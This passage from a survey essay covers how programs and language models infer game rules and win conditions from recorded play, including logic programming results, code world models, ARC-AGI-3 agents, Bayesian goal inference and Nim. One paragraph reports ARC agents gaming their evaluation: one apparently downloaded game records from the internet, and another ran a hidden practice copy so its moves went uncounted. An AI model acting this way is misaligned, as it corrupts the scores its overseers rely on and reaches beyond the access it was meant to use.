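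ILASP\* did best, with 86% balanced accuracy, but it learned only 40% of the relations perfectly. It scored higher on *goal* (92%) than on *terminal* (80%), possibly because the payoffs in some games' test records never changed, rather than because payoffs are easier to learn than endings. The constant guess scored 82% on *goal* and was perfect in 16 of the 50 games, which is possible only when the payoffs don't change. In sudoku, one of these games, a random player has almost no chance of completing the puzzle, so a learner can match the records without learning what a completed one looks like. ILASP\* learned *goal* perfectly in 23 games, and the constant guess was also perfect in 11 of them.

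In tic-tac-toe, ILASP\* learned the legal moves perfectly and scored 89% on the transitions, but only 51% on the payoffs, about the same as accepting everything. The constant guess scored 93% on the payoffs because the records include a payoff for every position, including the many in which nobody has won yet.

Endings are harder to guess, and they can also be missing from the records. The training examples for Untwisty Corridor, a kind of maze, contained no final positions, so ILASP\* returned an empty set of rules, under which the game never ends.

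### Why Connect Four is hard

The official *goal* rule for Connect Four has 14 clauses containing 72 literals (the individual statements that make up a clause). It defines a line in terms of rows, columns and diagonals, then reuses that definition. Without such helper definitions, the rule would need more than 400 literals. The learner therefore has to either invent the concept of a line or learn the much longer rule.

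Neither was feasible for the programs in the test. Metagol can invent words, but it struggles with more than eight clauses. ILASP\* could not invent words here, and it allowed at most five conditions in a rule. A rule for four in a row that works anywhere on the board needs seven conditions, four for the contents of the cells and three to place them side by side.

On the dataset's version of Connect Four, ILASP\* had a balanced accuracy of 94% on the *goal* relation, which gives the payoffs. This was just below the 98% for a constant guess. On the *terminal* relation, ILASP\* scored 58%, compared with 50% for a constant guess. Someone who looked only at the *goal* score might think that the program had nearly learned the rules for winning.

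Kaiser's program learned the same win condition from 25 videos in a minute and a half, because its language made lines easy to express. Learning the game was infeasible in the other language, so the choice of notation matters in practice.

### The dataset since then

Researchers still test new methods on these games. *Honey, I shrunk the hypothesis space (through logical preprocessing)* (2025), for example, includes them in its experiments, along with tasks about drug design and films. Its method uses background facts to discard useless rules before searching.

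The programs have also become much better. *ALBI* (2026) reports results on 30 standard tasks, nine of them from the game dataset. Popper solved all 30, in an average of 82 seconds. ALBI, which has a language model propose the rules and then checks them against the examples, also solved all 30 with each of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT 5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. It needed about 1.5 attempts per task, compared with Popper's 6.8, but took 4 to 20 times as long.

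The 40% from 2019 is therefore out of date as a measure of what such programs can do. But the dataset has 200 relations, and the nine solved tasks don't show how many of the others a current program could learn. Both programs also had some help. Popper received limits on the size of the rules, which ALBI did not use, while ALBI saw the original names of the relations in these tests. A language model can guess a good deal about the game from names like `beats` and `true_score` before it looks at any examples. The researchers also prepared versions of the tasks with meaningless names, which are closer to what an observer of an unfamiliar game would face.

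### Random play and skilled play

People usually learn games by watching others who are trying to win, but the players in Cropper and colleagues' data moved at random. In *Inducing game rules from varying quality game play*, Flynn (2020) tested whether the quality of play affects how well the rules are learned. He recorded matches of 36 of the 50 games, some played at random and some played by Sancho, the winner of the 2014 general game playing competition. Aleph, Metagol and ILASP then learned from eight random matches, eight Sancho matches or an equal mixture of the two, with 15 minutes for each relation. Flynn tested the learned rules on new matches of both kinds.

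It was not obvious whether random or skilled play would be better for learning the rules. Random players reach odd positions that reveal unusual rules, but they may never win. Skilled players win but avoid mistakes, so their games don't show what happens after a mistake. In the single-player version of Fizz Buzz, for example, Sancho always gave the correct answer. A learner that sees only these games has no evidence that a wrong answer leaves the score unchanged.

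Flynn found no significant overall trend. ILASP's balanced accuracy was between 71% and 73% in every condition, and Metagol's was always 51%. Aleph had the largest difference: after learning from Sancho's games, it scored 72% on Sancho's games and 65% on random games. Flynn calculated a p-value of 0.67 for this difference, so chance alone would often produce one at least as large.

This is weak evidence that the quality of play makes no difference. Metagol learned almost nothing in any condition. More data should have helped, but with 16 or 24 games instead of 8, ILASP ran out of time and its score fell to 50%. There were also differences in individual games. After learning from Sancho's games, ILASP had ten perfect scores when tested on Sancho's games but only five on random ones, as one would expect if some of its rules held only in the positions a skilled player reaches.

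The most useful findings for an observer are two false rules. One is about when the game ends:

```
terminal :- true_step(MAX)
```

Here MAX stands for the game's limit on the number of moves. Random players seldom finish a game, so nearly all their games stopped at the limit, and the position included a move counter. The rule fitted these records perfectly and often got a perfect score on other random games. It is partly true, since play does stop at the limit, but it leaves out every ending related to winning. It therefore fails on Sancho's games, which could end much earlier because Sancho won them.

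Flynn concluded that scores for *terminal* did not reflect what the programs had learned, and he dropped the relation from his experiments. The same problem may have inflated some of the perfect scores for *terminal* in the earlier study, which also used random play. It especially affects an observer without payoff labels who hopes to learn about the win condition from how games end, because she can't do so if every game she sees ends when the counter runs out.

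The other false rule is part of what Aleph offered as the *goal* relation for checkers:

```
goal(red, 0)
goal(black, 0)
goal(black, 8)
goal(red, 8)
```

These statements have no conditions, so they apply to every position. They entail that red's payoff is always 0 and also always 8. Aleph had listed the payoffs each player received in the training games. As Flynn notes, the list does not capture the original rule at all, yet it gets reasonable scores.

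A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose a payoff can be any whole number from 0 to 100, and the learner has memorised ten of them for each player. In a given position, each player has one true payoff and 100 false ones. If the true payoff is on the list, the rule accepts 100% of the true statements. It also accepts the nine other numbers on the list, so it rejects 91% of the false statements. Its balanced accuracy is therefore 95.5%, even though it ignores the board. An observer can expose the problem by querying the rule for one player's payoff in a single position, which returns ten answers instead of one.

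### Where the payoffs came from

In both studies, the data included the payoffs. Cropper and colleagues' software computed them from the official rules, and Flynn modified the game server to log a value for every player in every position. A program that reproduced these values had therefore recovered the rulebook payoff.

The players' choices contributed nothing to this. If Cropper and colleagues had used the misère game instead of tic-tac-toe, the random players would have produced the same games with the same probabilities, because they choose moves without regard to payoffs. Only the payoff labels in the records would have differed, and without them no method could have distinguished the two games.

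Sancho read the rules and played to win, so its choices depended on the payoffs, and a learner could in principle have used those choices as evidence. But each example for *goal* consists of a single position and the payoffs in it, so the programs never compared the move Sancho chose with the moves it passed up. A program that scored well on *goal* in these experiments therefore did not infer an objective from behaviour, even when the behaviour was skilled.

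Logic programming can learn from a player's choices by using them as examples. *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies* (2026) sets up the problem this way for chess. The positive examples are moves that a player's policy selects in given positions, and the negative examples are moves it does not select. The learned rules describe the player's strategy in readable terms. An observer could use them to predict the player's next move, but they do not include a win condition.

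## Learning the rules as program code with language models

Connect Four was hard for logic programming systems partly because they had no short way to describe a line. A language model that writes Python can describe one with a loop, and its training data probably includes programs that do so. The program the model writes to implement a game's rules is called a code world model. Other software can run it, test it and use it to plan moves.

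### Writing, testing and repairing the program

Murphy and his colleagues at Google DeepMind had the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro write such programs for ten games. For each game, their system took these steps:

1. It played five games with random moves and recorded the states, the legal moves and the payoffs.
2. It gave the model a description of the rules in words and asked for a Python program in the format of the OpenSpiel library.
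3. It turned each recorded move into a test of whether the program gave the same results as the record.
4. When a test failed, it sent the error message back to the model and asked for a corrected program. It stopped when every test passed or after about 500 attempts.
5. It then used the finished program to plan moves in matches against other players.

Suppose the first program for tic-tac-toe checks rows and columns but leaves out the diagonals. If O won one of the recorded games on a diagonal, the test for the last move fails because the program returns payoffs of 0 and 0 instead of −1 and 1. The error message contains both pairs of payoffs, which is usually enough for the model to find the mistake.

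The planner is Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many continuations inside the program and favors moves that have led to good payoffs. It ran 1,000 simulations before each move. For games with hidden information, such as poker, the model also had to write a function that guesses what the player cannot see.

Murphy and his colleagues invented four of the ten games so that they could not have appeared in the model's training data. In generalized tic-tac-toe, a player wins by getting four in a row on a six-by-six board. Generalized chess has a five-by-five board and unfamiliar pieces, and a player wins by capturing the enemy general. Quadranto and Hand of War have hidden information.

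The table gives each program's transition accuracy, which is the share of tests it passed on 10,000 moves from new games. It also gives the system's average number of calls to the model and the results of matches against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its own moves given the same rules and five records.

| Game | Transition accuracy | Model calls | Result when moving first / second |
|---|---|---|---|
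| Tic-tac-toe | 100% | 2 | Won 5% / 0%, drew the rest |
| Connect Four | 100% | 2 | Won 100% / 100% |
| Backgammon | 99.9% | 17 | Won 100% / 100% |
| Generalized tic-tac-toe | 100% | 2 | Won 89% / 93% |
| Generalized chess | 100% | 5 | Won 100% / 100% |
| Quadranto | 100% | 6 | Won 91% / 75% |
| Hand of War | 98.1% | 144 | Won 35% / 33% |
| Leduc poker | 99.8% | 4 | Average payoff −0.03 / 1.55 |
| Bargaining | 98.3% | 23 | Average payoff 8.9 / 8.8, against 3.3 / 4.7 |
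| Gin rummy | 74.6% | 500 | Average payoff 120.5 / 123.0 |

The accuracies achieved from five recorded games are very high, except in gin rummy, whose scoring has many stages. The win rates are harder to interpret. Players could not see a list of legal moves, and a player who failed to make a valid move forfeited. Gemini forfeited all 200 backgammon matches, 189 of the 200 generalized chess matches, and nearly every gin rummy match. Any opponent that made legal moves would have won those matches, whatever it was trying to achieve. The results in Connect Four and generalized tic-tac-toe are better evidence that the programs had the right win condition, because Gemini forfeited only three of those 400 matches.

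High transition accuracy doesn't guarantee good play either. Against a planner that had the true rules, the agent won only 8% of backgammon matches when it moved first and 7% when it moved second. In Hand of War, it lost more often than it won, even against a player that moved at random. When the model wrote a different kind of function for guessing the hidden information, the agent beat the random player about 60% of the time, although the transition accuracy was almost the same.

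### What the model had to infer

The model had to infer very little about winning because the prompt gave the name of the game and the full rules, including the win condition. For tic-tac-toe, the rules defined the winner as "the first player to get three of their marks in a row". For generalized chess, they listed how each piece moves and included the sentence "Capturing this piece wins the game." The recorded games also included the payoffs, which the tests checked. The model mostly had to work out how the records represented a position and resolve details that the rules left unclear.

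The records alone would often not have been enough to establish how a game ends. When both players move at random, 8 in 63 games of tic-tac-toe end in a draw, so five random games contain no draw about half the time. Records without a draw would fit the rule "whoever moved last wins", but according to the rules text, a full board without a line is a draw.

Bargaining is an exception because its text gives general negotiation advice, such as being patient and starting with an ambitious offer, instead of the rules. The text omits how the game scores an agreement, so the model had to get the payoffs from the records or from memory. Its program was still 98.3% accurate, but the game's source code was already on the internet, so memory may have helped a great deal.

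For the games with hidden information, Murphy and his colleagues also ran a harder version of the experiment, in which they removed that information and the other player's moves from the game records. The model still received the rules text, and the tests still included the player's own payoff at the end. None of these experiments shows that a language model can find a win condition that nobody has described or labeled.

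### Training a small model to write games

The method is expensive because it uses a large model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and needs repeated corrections. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* tests whether training can teach a model with only 3 billion parameters the same skill. The researchers collected 30 games and used 23 for training. They first trained the model on correct programs for these games, then used reinforcement learning, in which an automatic checker scored each program the model wrote.

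The checker's four parts tested whether the program compiled and had the required functions, behaved consistently in random play, gave the right results in about five written scenarios, and handled hidden information correctly. The table shows the average scores on the seven games left out of training. Each model wrote 25 programs per game and had no chance to correct them.

| Check | Small model before training | After training | GPT-4o |
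|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 77.5% | 86.3% | 98.4% |
| Random play | 70.2% | 75.1% | 84.6% |
| Scenarios | 8.5% | 14.4% | 33.8% |
| Hidden information | 3.3% | 5.3% | 14.0% |
| Overall | 47.3% | 53.2% | 66.7% |

Only the scenarios test whether the program follows the rules of the particular game, and the trained model still failed most of them. Its overall score is much higher because a program can run smoothly while implementing the wrong game. A version trained only with reinforcement learning wrote some programs for Quadranto that never marked the game as over. A planner using one of them would have no signal for when to stop and count the payoffs.

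A larger language model wrote the scenarios from the rules, so the scenarios may contain mistakes. The small model received the rules in words and a written example of play. Its low scores therefore reflect trouble translating known rules into code, which is easier than discovering the rules.

### Ten frames of an arcade game

*From Gameplay Traces to Game Mechanics* comes closer to discovery, because in some of its tests the model sees only the play. Jiwatode, Dockhorn and Rosenhahn sorted 80 arcade games into nine groups by the similarity of their descriptions, and took one game from each group. They gave language models a trace of ten frames from each game and asked for the rules in VGDL. The amount of other information varied:

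| Level | What the model received in addition to the trace |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | The grammar of VGDL and an example from another game |
| 2 | The grammar, the game's name and a description of it |
| 3 | The grammar and descriptions of several games, including the right one |
| 4 | The game's VGDL file without its rules for collisions and endings |

At each level, the model wrote two VGDL files of the rules. It wrote one directly. For the other, it first wrote a causal model of the objects, the possible actions and how they affect each other, then translated this into VGDL. Other language models, which were not told how each file was produced, compared both with the true one and chose the better.

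The judges usually preferred the version based on a causal model. The highest rate was 81%, from the small model Qwen3-8B judging files it had written itself. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus each preferred the causal version of those files 66.7% of the time. For files written by a larger model, QwQ-32B, these three judges preferred the causal version 52% to 64% of the time.

The causal version's advantage was largest at level 0, where the language model had only the trace. Of the files Qwen3-8B wrote at that level, the causal version won 91.7% of comparisons. At level 4, where most of the file was already provided, the direct version won 62.5%. This may be because the template for the causal model showed the language model what to include, with a heading for the conditions for winning and losing, for example.

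The researchers did not score those conditions separately, so it is difficult to know how well the models recovered them. A preference only means that one file was better than the other, and both could have the wrong ending. The researchers also measured how similar each file's text was to the original, but a reversed win condition would barely affect this measure. In the maze game Brainman, the rules for endings take up two of the file's roughly 40 lines. One makes the player lose when the avatar disappears, and the other makes the player win when the exit disappears, which happens when the avatar reaches it. Exchanging `True` and `False` would reverse the objective and leave nearly all the text unchanged.

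Ten frames are also too few to show many of the endings. In Boulderchase, the player must collect at least nine gems and then reach an exit. This takes at least ten moves, even if the gems lie in a row leading to the exit, and ten frames cover only nine moves. A trace from the start of the game could therefore show the player dying, but not winning. The recording also stops after ten frames whether or not the game has ended, so its last frame gives no information about when the game ends. Flynn's learners had a similar problem with random games that stopped at the move limit.

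At levels 2 and 3, a model could get the objective from the descriptions, which usually include how to win. At levels 0 and 1, it had to guess from the objects on the screen and what it had learned about similar games. A guess that the player wants to reach a door at the end of a maze will often be right, but it isn't based on anything the player did.

### An agent that writes its own rulebook

In the experiments so far, the learner received a fixed set of records. In *Cogito, Ergo Ludo*, Wang, Wu and Xu (2025) built an agent that plays repeatedly and writes down what it learns. It starts with an empty rulebook and a list of available actions. It plays Minesweeper, Sokoban and Frozen Lake, in which a player crosses a grid without falling into a hole. After each game, it receives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure.

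During a game, the language model uses the rulebook to predict what each possible move will do, and chooses the move with the best predicted result. After every five games, it compares the latest trace with its rulebook and revises the rules. It also keeps a separate list of strategy advice. Meanwhile, reinforcement learning adjusts the model itself to succeed more often.

The agent's success rate reached 54% in Minesweeper, 84% in Sokoban and 97% in Frozen Lake. The same model reached only 26% in Minesweeper when it was given the true rules but no training. Because the agent was also trained, this gap doesn't show that discovering the rules is better than receiving them. A fairer comparison is with two versions of the agent that also trained on Minesweeper. One kept no rulebook and barely improved. The other, which wrote its rulebook once and never revised it, improved at first but then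 got worse.

The rulebook includes a section on the objective. For Minesweeper, this section wrongly states that the board has no unrevealed cells at the end of a won game. The player wins by revealing all the safe cells, and the mines stay covered. Another line of the same section gives the condition correctly. In an example of play from Wang and colleagues, the agent correctly predicts a win on a board where three mines are still covered.

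An observer who read only the first line would therefore be wrong about what the agent was trying to do. An agent's written account of its objective is useful evidence, but observers should check it against the agent's moves.

The reward is the agent's only feedback on success, so it has to work out which boards earn a 1. This is concept learning from payoff labels, except that the agent influences which boards it sees. The rulebook started empty, but the language model's training data almost certainly included text about Minesweeper, which probably helped.

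### Games that come without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation designed the games in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) to prevent that kind of help. Each game appears on a 64-by-64 grid of colored cells. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to discover both what the actions do and how to win.

The designers avoided letters, numbers, recognizable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They also tried to make each game unlike existing video games and the others in the set. They checked whether a single program that solved two games could be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If it could, the games were probably too similar. Each game has a longer informal name, but the foundation publishes only a four-character code, because the name could hint at the goal.

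Each game has at least six levels, which share the same basic rules but add new complications. After each action, the player learns whether play continues, they have failed, or the level is complete. This payoff label doesn't identify which features of the position completed the level.

The player also has to reach a winning position before it can learn from one. The first level is easy enough that random moves sometimes complete it. Later levels had to remain unsolved after a million random moves, so a player needs some idea of the goal to finish them. The 25 public games have 183 levels, so completing a game gives the player about seven examples of a win. That is similar to the eight won games in Kaiser's tic-tac-toe videos, but the ARC player has to find the examples itself.

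The score compares the player's number of actions with that of people playing for the first time. As *VISTA* (2026) explains, a completed level earns 100% if the player matches the human number, up to 115% if it uses fewer actions, and less than 100% if it uses more. Later levels count for more. An unfinished level earns nothing, and the player cannot make up for it by being quick on others. A high score therefore requires working out the goal without much trial and error.

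When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, people could solve all the games, but the leading AI systems scored below 1%. Scores have since risen quickly, but they depend heavily on the software around the model. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer models on the 25 public games, which the foundation treats as an easier demonstration set. The models scored between 1.2% and 20.2% in the official basic setup, which has no extra tools, and between 86.1% and 99.2% with a system that helped them write and check programs.

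### Agents that write the games as code

Several agents for ARC-AGI-3 write a program that models the game while they play it. In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, Rodionov (2026) had a coding agent maintain a Python model of each game, including a function to check for the goal. After each change, the agent checked whether the program reproduced everything the agent had seen. It planned moves inside the program before making them in the real game. With GPT-5.5, it completed 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58.1%.

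Zeng and colleagues' system, *Schema*, uses a similar method. The agent's program predicts the result of each action, including whether it will complete the level. Suppose the agent's theory is that a level ends when a key touches a door. The agent plans a route that brings them together, and the program predicts that the last move will complete the level. If the level continues, the prediction was wrong. The system then cancels any moves left in the plan, and the agent has a counterexample to that theory.

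Using Claude Fable 5, the system completed all 25 public games and scored 99.2%, taking 57% as many actions as the human players. The same model scored 58.7% in its ordinary coding setup, where it could write notes and run programs but did not have *Schema*'s tools for checking and planning.

Researchers disagree about how much the code itself contributes. Zeng and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten games that took people the most actions. The full system scored 72.9%, while a version that described the game in prose scored 58.8%. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, compared four versions of an agent on all 25 games and found smaller differences. One version kept a description in words, and the other three kept a program too. Two of those three were asked to simplify the program, and one of those two also checked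 it against the record.

| Model and reasoning effort | Words | Program | Program, simplified | Program, simplified and checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2% | 33.5% | 30.6% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7% | 44.7% | 53.1% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9% | 51.2% | 58.4% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5% | 69.7% | 73.1% | 74.8% |

The version with checks always did best, but sometimes by only a small margin. Merely requiring a program made GPT-5.5 worse. With the newer GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort, the version that kept only a description in words completed every level and used 41% fewer actions than people did. All the versions could run short pieces of code, so the comparison did not test reasoning without programs.

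For an observer, though, a program has an advantage that the scores don't measure, because it states a win condition precisely enough to test on positions that have not come up yet. A program that leaves out a rule may still pass every check if no recorded move depended on that rule. Rodionov also cites an analysis of 160 recorded attempts in which some agents completed an early level by finding a winning position without understanding why it won, and had not learned a rule that worked on later levels.

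### Memory that looks like discovery

A language model may appear to infer a game's rules when it has only recognized the game. This is a serious problem for well-known games like Connect Four, because the model could write the whole program from the name alone. Researchers have tried several ways to prevent or measure this.

One is to find out how much the model can do with the name alone. In another part of *From Gameplay Traces to Game Mechanics*, models had to match traces to the nine games using written descriptions. Qwen3-8B was right about 80% of the time with an expert's descriptions, but only about 45% when it wrote the descriptions itself from the games' names. The researchers conclude that the model did not know the games well. But guessing would be right only 11% of the time, so the names still helped.

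Another option is to hide the game's name, which is difficult when the agent can run code. In an early version of his experiments, Rodionov kept the names of the ARC games out of the prompt, but an agent could find them elsewhere on the computer. In one run, the agent appears to have used the name to download a record of the game's results or similar material from the internet. Another agent started a second copy of the game to practice without its moves being counted. Rodionov discarded these results, blocked general internet access and removed every mention of the games' names and of ARC.

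A model can sometimes recognize the format even when the prompt gives no name. The ARC Prize Foundation's earlier puzzles represented each color as a number. While solving one, Gemini 3 referred to the correct colors, although the prompt had not mentioned ARC or explained the numbers. The foundation takes this as strong evidence that the model had learned from ARC data, and therefore keeps some of the *ARC-AGI-3* games private.

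Coding agents have scored nearly 100% only on the public games, which were available before the release of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so those models might have seen the games in training. Zeng and colleagues report that models trained on data from before the games came out score at most 30% in the basic setup. But memory can't easily explain why *Schema* raised Claude Fable 5's score by 40 points, since the model had the same memory in both setups. Better checking and planning seem a more likely explanation than the tools helping the model use what it remembered.

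Changing a game's appearance is another way to make it harder to recognize. *DiG-bench* (2026), a set of text games with hidden rules and win conditions, includes an additional experiment that imitates the logic of five public ARC games using short strings of characters. The experiment was designed to test how much of the games' difficulty came from vision, but a model that had memorized the original grids would also have trouble using that memory on the strings. The string versions are imperfect matches because some of the original puzzles depend on spatial layout.

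*Workspace Optimization* (2026) points out that even in new games, language models bring strong expectations from other video games about what objects mean and what the goal is likely to be. These expectations help a player find a goal within a few hundred moves. When they are wrong, the player may keep interpreting new events as support for its mistake.

A familiar game with a changed win condition would separate memory from inference more clearly than a new game does. A model that sees a three-by-three grid with X's and O's will probably write that three in a line wins. In misère tic-tac-toe, where three in a line loses, a single labeled result would contradict that rule. Without labels, the model would have to give the players' choices more weight than everything it had learned about tic-tac-toe in training.

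## Inferring the win condition from moves alone

Suppose an observer has complete records of the moves in many Connect Four games, but no results. Every game stops when someone completes a line of four or when the board is full, and no earlier position contains a line of four. She can be fairly confident that four in a row ends the game. But she can't tell from the final positions whether completing the line wins or loses, since the player who completes it moves last either way.

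Even if the observer knew that the players were flawless, she could not tell from how their games ended whether completing a line wins or loses. The first player wins ordinary Connect Four with perfect play. Steele and Larremore (2024), in *Misere Connect Four is Solved*, showed that the second player wins the reversed game, in which completing a line loses. The second player wins that game when the first player completes a line, so the observer would see the first player complete the line in both games.

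She can learn more from the earlier moves. *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware* (2025) works out the result of perfect play from every position in the ordinary game. Of the seven opening moves, only the one in the centre column wins, while two draw and four lose. In the reversed game, all seven lose against perfect replies. A flawless player therefore always opens in the centre in the ordinary game, but has no such reason in the reversed one. Later in the game, as in tic-tac-toe, she can watch whether players complete lines or avoid them.

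### What resigned games hide

Many games between strong players never reach a final position, because the losing player resigns. In the board game Go, players surround territory with stones, and whoever has more points at the end wins. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. The last three ended in resignation after 176, 180 and 280 moves, according to the match log in Hassabis (2016), *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge*. In *Challenge Match*, a commentary by Fan, Gu and Zhou, Fan recalls thinking that the fifth game would finally be decided by counting points, but Lee resigned.

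An observer of that match would never have seen a score decide a game. She could compare the final positions, but their common feature is that one side is behind, which she can't recognize without knowing that territory counts. If the records mark each resignation and she knows what resigning means, she has a payoff label; otherwise, she sees only that someone stopped playing.

A player's decision to resign is some evidence about its objective. A player who wants only to win gives up nothing by resigning a lost game, but one who wants to lose by as few points as possible should play on. In *Leela Zero Score*, Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022) matched two kinds of Go program against each other. One kind learned from wins and losses, and resigned when it estimated its chance of winning at under 1%. The other learned from the number of points, and its training games had no resignation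 threshold.

### Comparing goals by the moves they predict

Bayes' theorem gives the observer a way to combine many small pieces of evidence. She lists the possible goals and gives each a prior probability, which is how likely she thought it before seeing any moves. She then multiplies each prior by the probability of every recorded move under that goal:

P(*G* | moves) ∝ P(*G*) × P(*a*₁ | *s*₁, *G*) × P(*a*₂ | *s*₂, *G*) × …

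Here *G* is a goal and *a*₁ is the move the player made in position *s*₁. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so she divides each value by the total over all goals to get probabilities that sum to 1.

To find the probability of a move, she needs a model of how the player chooses. The usual model is a noisily rational player, who makes each move with probability proportional to exp(β·*v*), where *v* is the move's expected payoff, which now depends on the goal.

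Suppose a Connect Four player can complete a line in one column, and each of the other six columns leads to a draw. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, and β is 2. In the ordinary game, the player completes the line with probability e²/(e² + 6), or about 55%. In the reversed game, the probability is e⁻²/(e⁻² + 6), or about 2%. A single completed line therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the ordinary game by 25.

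The model allows for mistakes, so one strange move doesn't rule out a goal. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) extended this idea to agents that plan imperfectly and change their plans. The program could infer a goal from a sequence of actions that failed to reach it, including sequences in which the agent had to backtrack, and was more accurate than Bayesian versions of inverse reinforcement learning.

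All this assumes the true goal is on the list. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) identifies finding plausible goals as the main difficulty in open-ended settings. Its experiments use a word-spelling game called Block Words, where a program can list every English word the blocks allow. Instead of using the full list, the proposed method guesses goals from what it has seen so far, then tests whether each guess explains the earlier actions. In a board game, an observer can base such guesses on final positions. In Connect Four, these suggest "make four in a row" and "avoid making four in a row", and the observer can then use the moves to choose between the two.

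### Nim and misère Nim

Nim is simple enough to show exactly which moves distinguish a game from its reverse. It starts with several heaps of counters, and on each turn a player takes one or more counters from a single heap. Whoever takes the last counter wins the normal game but loses the reversed version, called misère. If the heaps start with 3, 4 and 5 counters, the first can hold 0 to 3 counters, the second 0 to 4 and the third 0 to 5, so there are 4 × 5 × 6 = 120 positions.

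The theory comes from Bouton (1901), *Nim, A Game with a Complete Mathematical Theory*. He calls a position safe if the player who leaves it can always win. In ordinary Nim, you can test for this by writing the heap sizes in binary, one above another. The position is safe if every column contains an even number of ones.

```
3 = 011        1 = 001
4 = 100        4 = 100
5 = 101        5 = 101
not safe       safe
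```

The middle column on the left has a single one, so the starting position is unsafe. The first player can make it safe by taking two counters from the heap of 3. Bouton proves that every move from a safe position leaves an unsafe one, and that a player facing an unsafe position can always make it safe. A winning move is therefore one that leaves a safe position.

Misère Nim has the same safe positions as normal Nim as long as some heap holds at least 2 counters. Once no heap holds more than 1, the rule reverses, and a position is safe only if the number of counters left is odd.

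This divides the 120 positions into three groups:

| Position | Number | Winning moves in the two games |
|---|---|---|
| Two or three heaps of at least 2 | 76 | The same |
| Exactly one heap of at least 2 | 36 | One in each game, always different |
| No heap above 1 | 8 | No choice that matters |

In the 76 positions, every move leaves at least one heap with 2 or more counters. The same resulting positions are safe in both games, so the same moves win in both. Of the 76 positions, 14 are themselves safe, so the player to move has no winning move in either game.

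In the 8 positions, each heap is empty or holds a single counter. A player can only take one counter, and it makes no difference which. (One of the 8 is the empty board, where play is over.)

Each of the 36 positions has one large heap and two heaps that hold 0 or 1 counters. The large heap can be the first, with 2 or 3 counters, the second, with 2 to 4, or the third, with 2 to 5. That makes nine possibilities, each with four arrangements of the other two heaps. To win, the player must reduce the large heap to 0 or 1, whichever leaves an even number of single counters in ordinary Nim or an odd number in misère Nim. Exactly one move therefore wins each game, and the two moves are never the same. Any other move leaves exactly one heap of 2 or more, from which the opponent can win either game.

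For example, the first player takes two counters from the heap of 3, and the second takes the whole heap of 5. This leaves heaps of 1 and 4. The first player should now take three from the heap of 4 in ordinary Nim, leaving 1 and 1, or all four in misère Nim, leaving a single counter for the opponent.

Suppose the player finds the winning move 90% of the time in either game, and takes three. In ordinary Nim, this is the winning move, so its probability is 0.9. In misère Nim, the winning move is to take all four, so the probability of taking three is at most 0.1. Taking three is therefore at least 9 times as probable in ordinary Nim, and 36 times as probable if the player makes each of the four possible mistakes equally often.

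In the other 84 positions, this ratio is 1 as long as the player makes the same kinds of mistakes in both games, so an observer could record thousands of moves from them without learning whether taking the last counter wins or loses. But if she initially thinks the two games are equally likely, seeing one winning move for ordinary Nim from the group of 36 makes her at least 90% confident that the game is ordinary Nim, and seeing two makes her almost 99% confident.

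The observer's confidence also depends on the prior. Bouton thought the misère version of the three-heap game was more widely known. An observer who therefore started with odds of 2 to 1 in favour of misère would be at least 82% confident in ordinary Nim after one such move.

Every complete game includes at least one of these informative moves. The game starts with three heaps of 2 or more, and each move can reduce the number of such heaps by at most one, so play must reach a position with exactly one left. Eventually someone reduces that heap to 0 or 1, which is the winning move in one of the two games. But a second player who knows Bouton's theory could resign after the first move, because the position is lost in both games, and the record would then contain only one move, which is correct in both.

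### How often players find the best move

The figure of 90% is an assumption, and real programs don't always reach it. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained programs to play Nim with AlphaZero's method, in which a neural network learns by playing against itself. The programs became strong on small boards, but on larger ones the network's estimates of who was winning were often no better than guesses. Zhou and Riis attribute this to the difficulty of learning whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of ones, on which the winning strategy depends.

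*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) compares similar programs with perfect players. Over complete games of Connect Four, the program made a best move 78.5% of the time, but only 58.9% of the time in positions reached by random moves. In Chomp, in which players bite pieces off a rectangular bar and try to avoid the poisoned corner, it made a best move 60.9% of the time on one board and 47.4% on a larger one.

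These averages hide variation that helps an observer of Nim. Kong and colleagues' Chomp program became reliable only near the end of the game, when little of the board was left. Zhou and Riis's Nim programs also did better near the end, where they could search the remaining moves. The positions that separate Nim from misère Nim come late, so a program that opens badly may still play them well. But if the observer assumes too much skill, she will be overconfident. A player who finds the winning move 60% of the time guarantees a ratio of 1.5, compared with 9 at 90%.

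Measuring a player's skill requires an assumption about its objective. The Connect Four solver that Kong and colleagues used scores faster wins higher, so some of the program's "mistakes" may have been moves that still won. A program with no preference for quick wins would have no reason to avoid these moves.

### Winning more often or by more

The same problem arises in Go, where an observer can know how to count territory but not how the player values it. One player may try to maximize the chance of winning, and another the margin. If *x* is the final difference in points, the first player's payoff is 1 when *x* is positive and −1 when it is negative, while the second player's payoff is *x*.

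A player who maximizes the chance of winning and one who maximizes the expected margin often have the same best move. Their best moves differ when a player can give up points for safety. Suppose a cautious move wins by half a point for certain, while an ambitious one wins by 20 points nine times in ten and loses by 10 otherwise. The ambitious move has an expected margin of 17 points, so the player who maximizes the margin should choose it, while the other should choose the cautious move.

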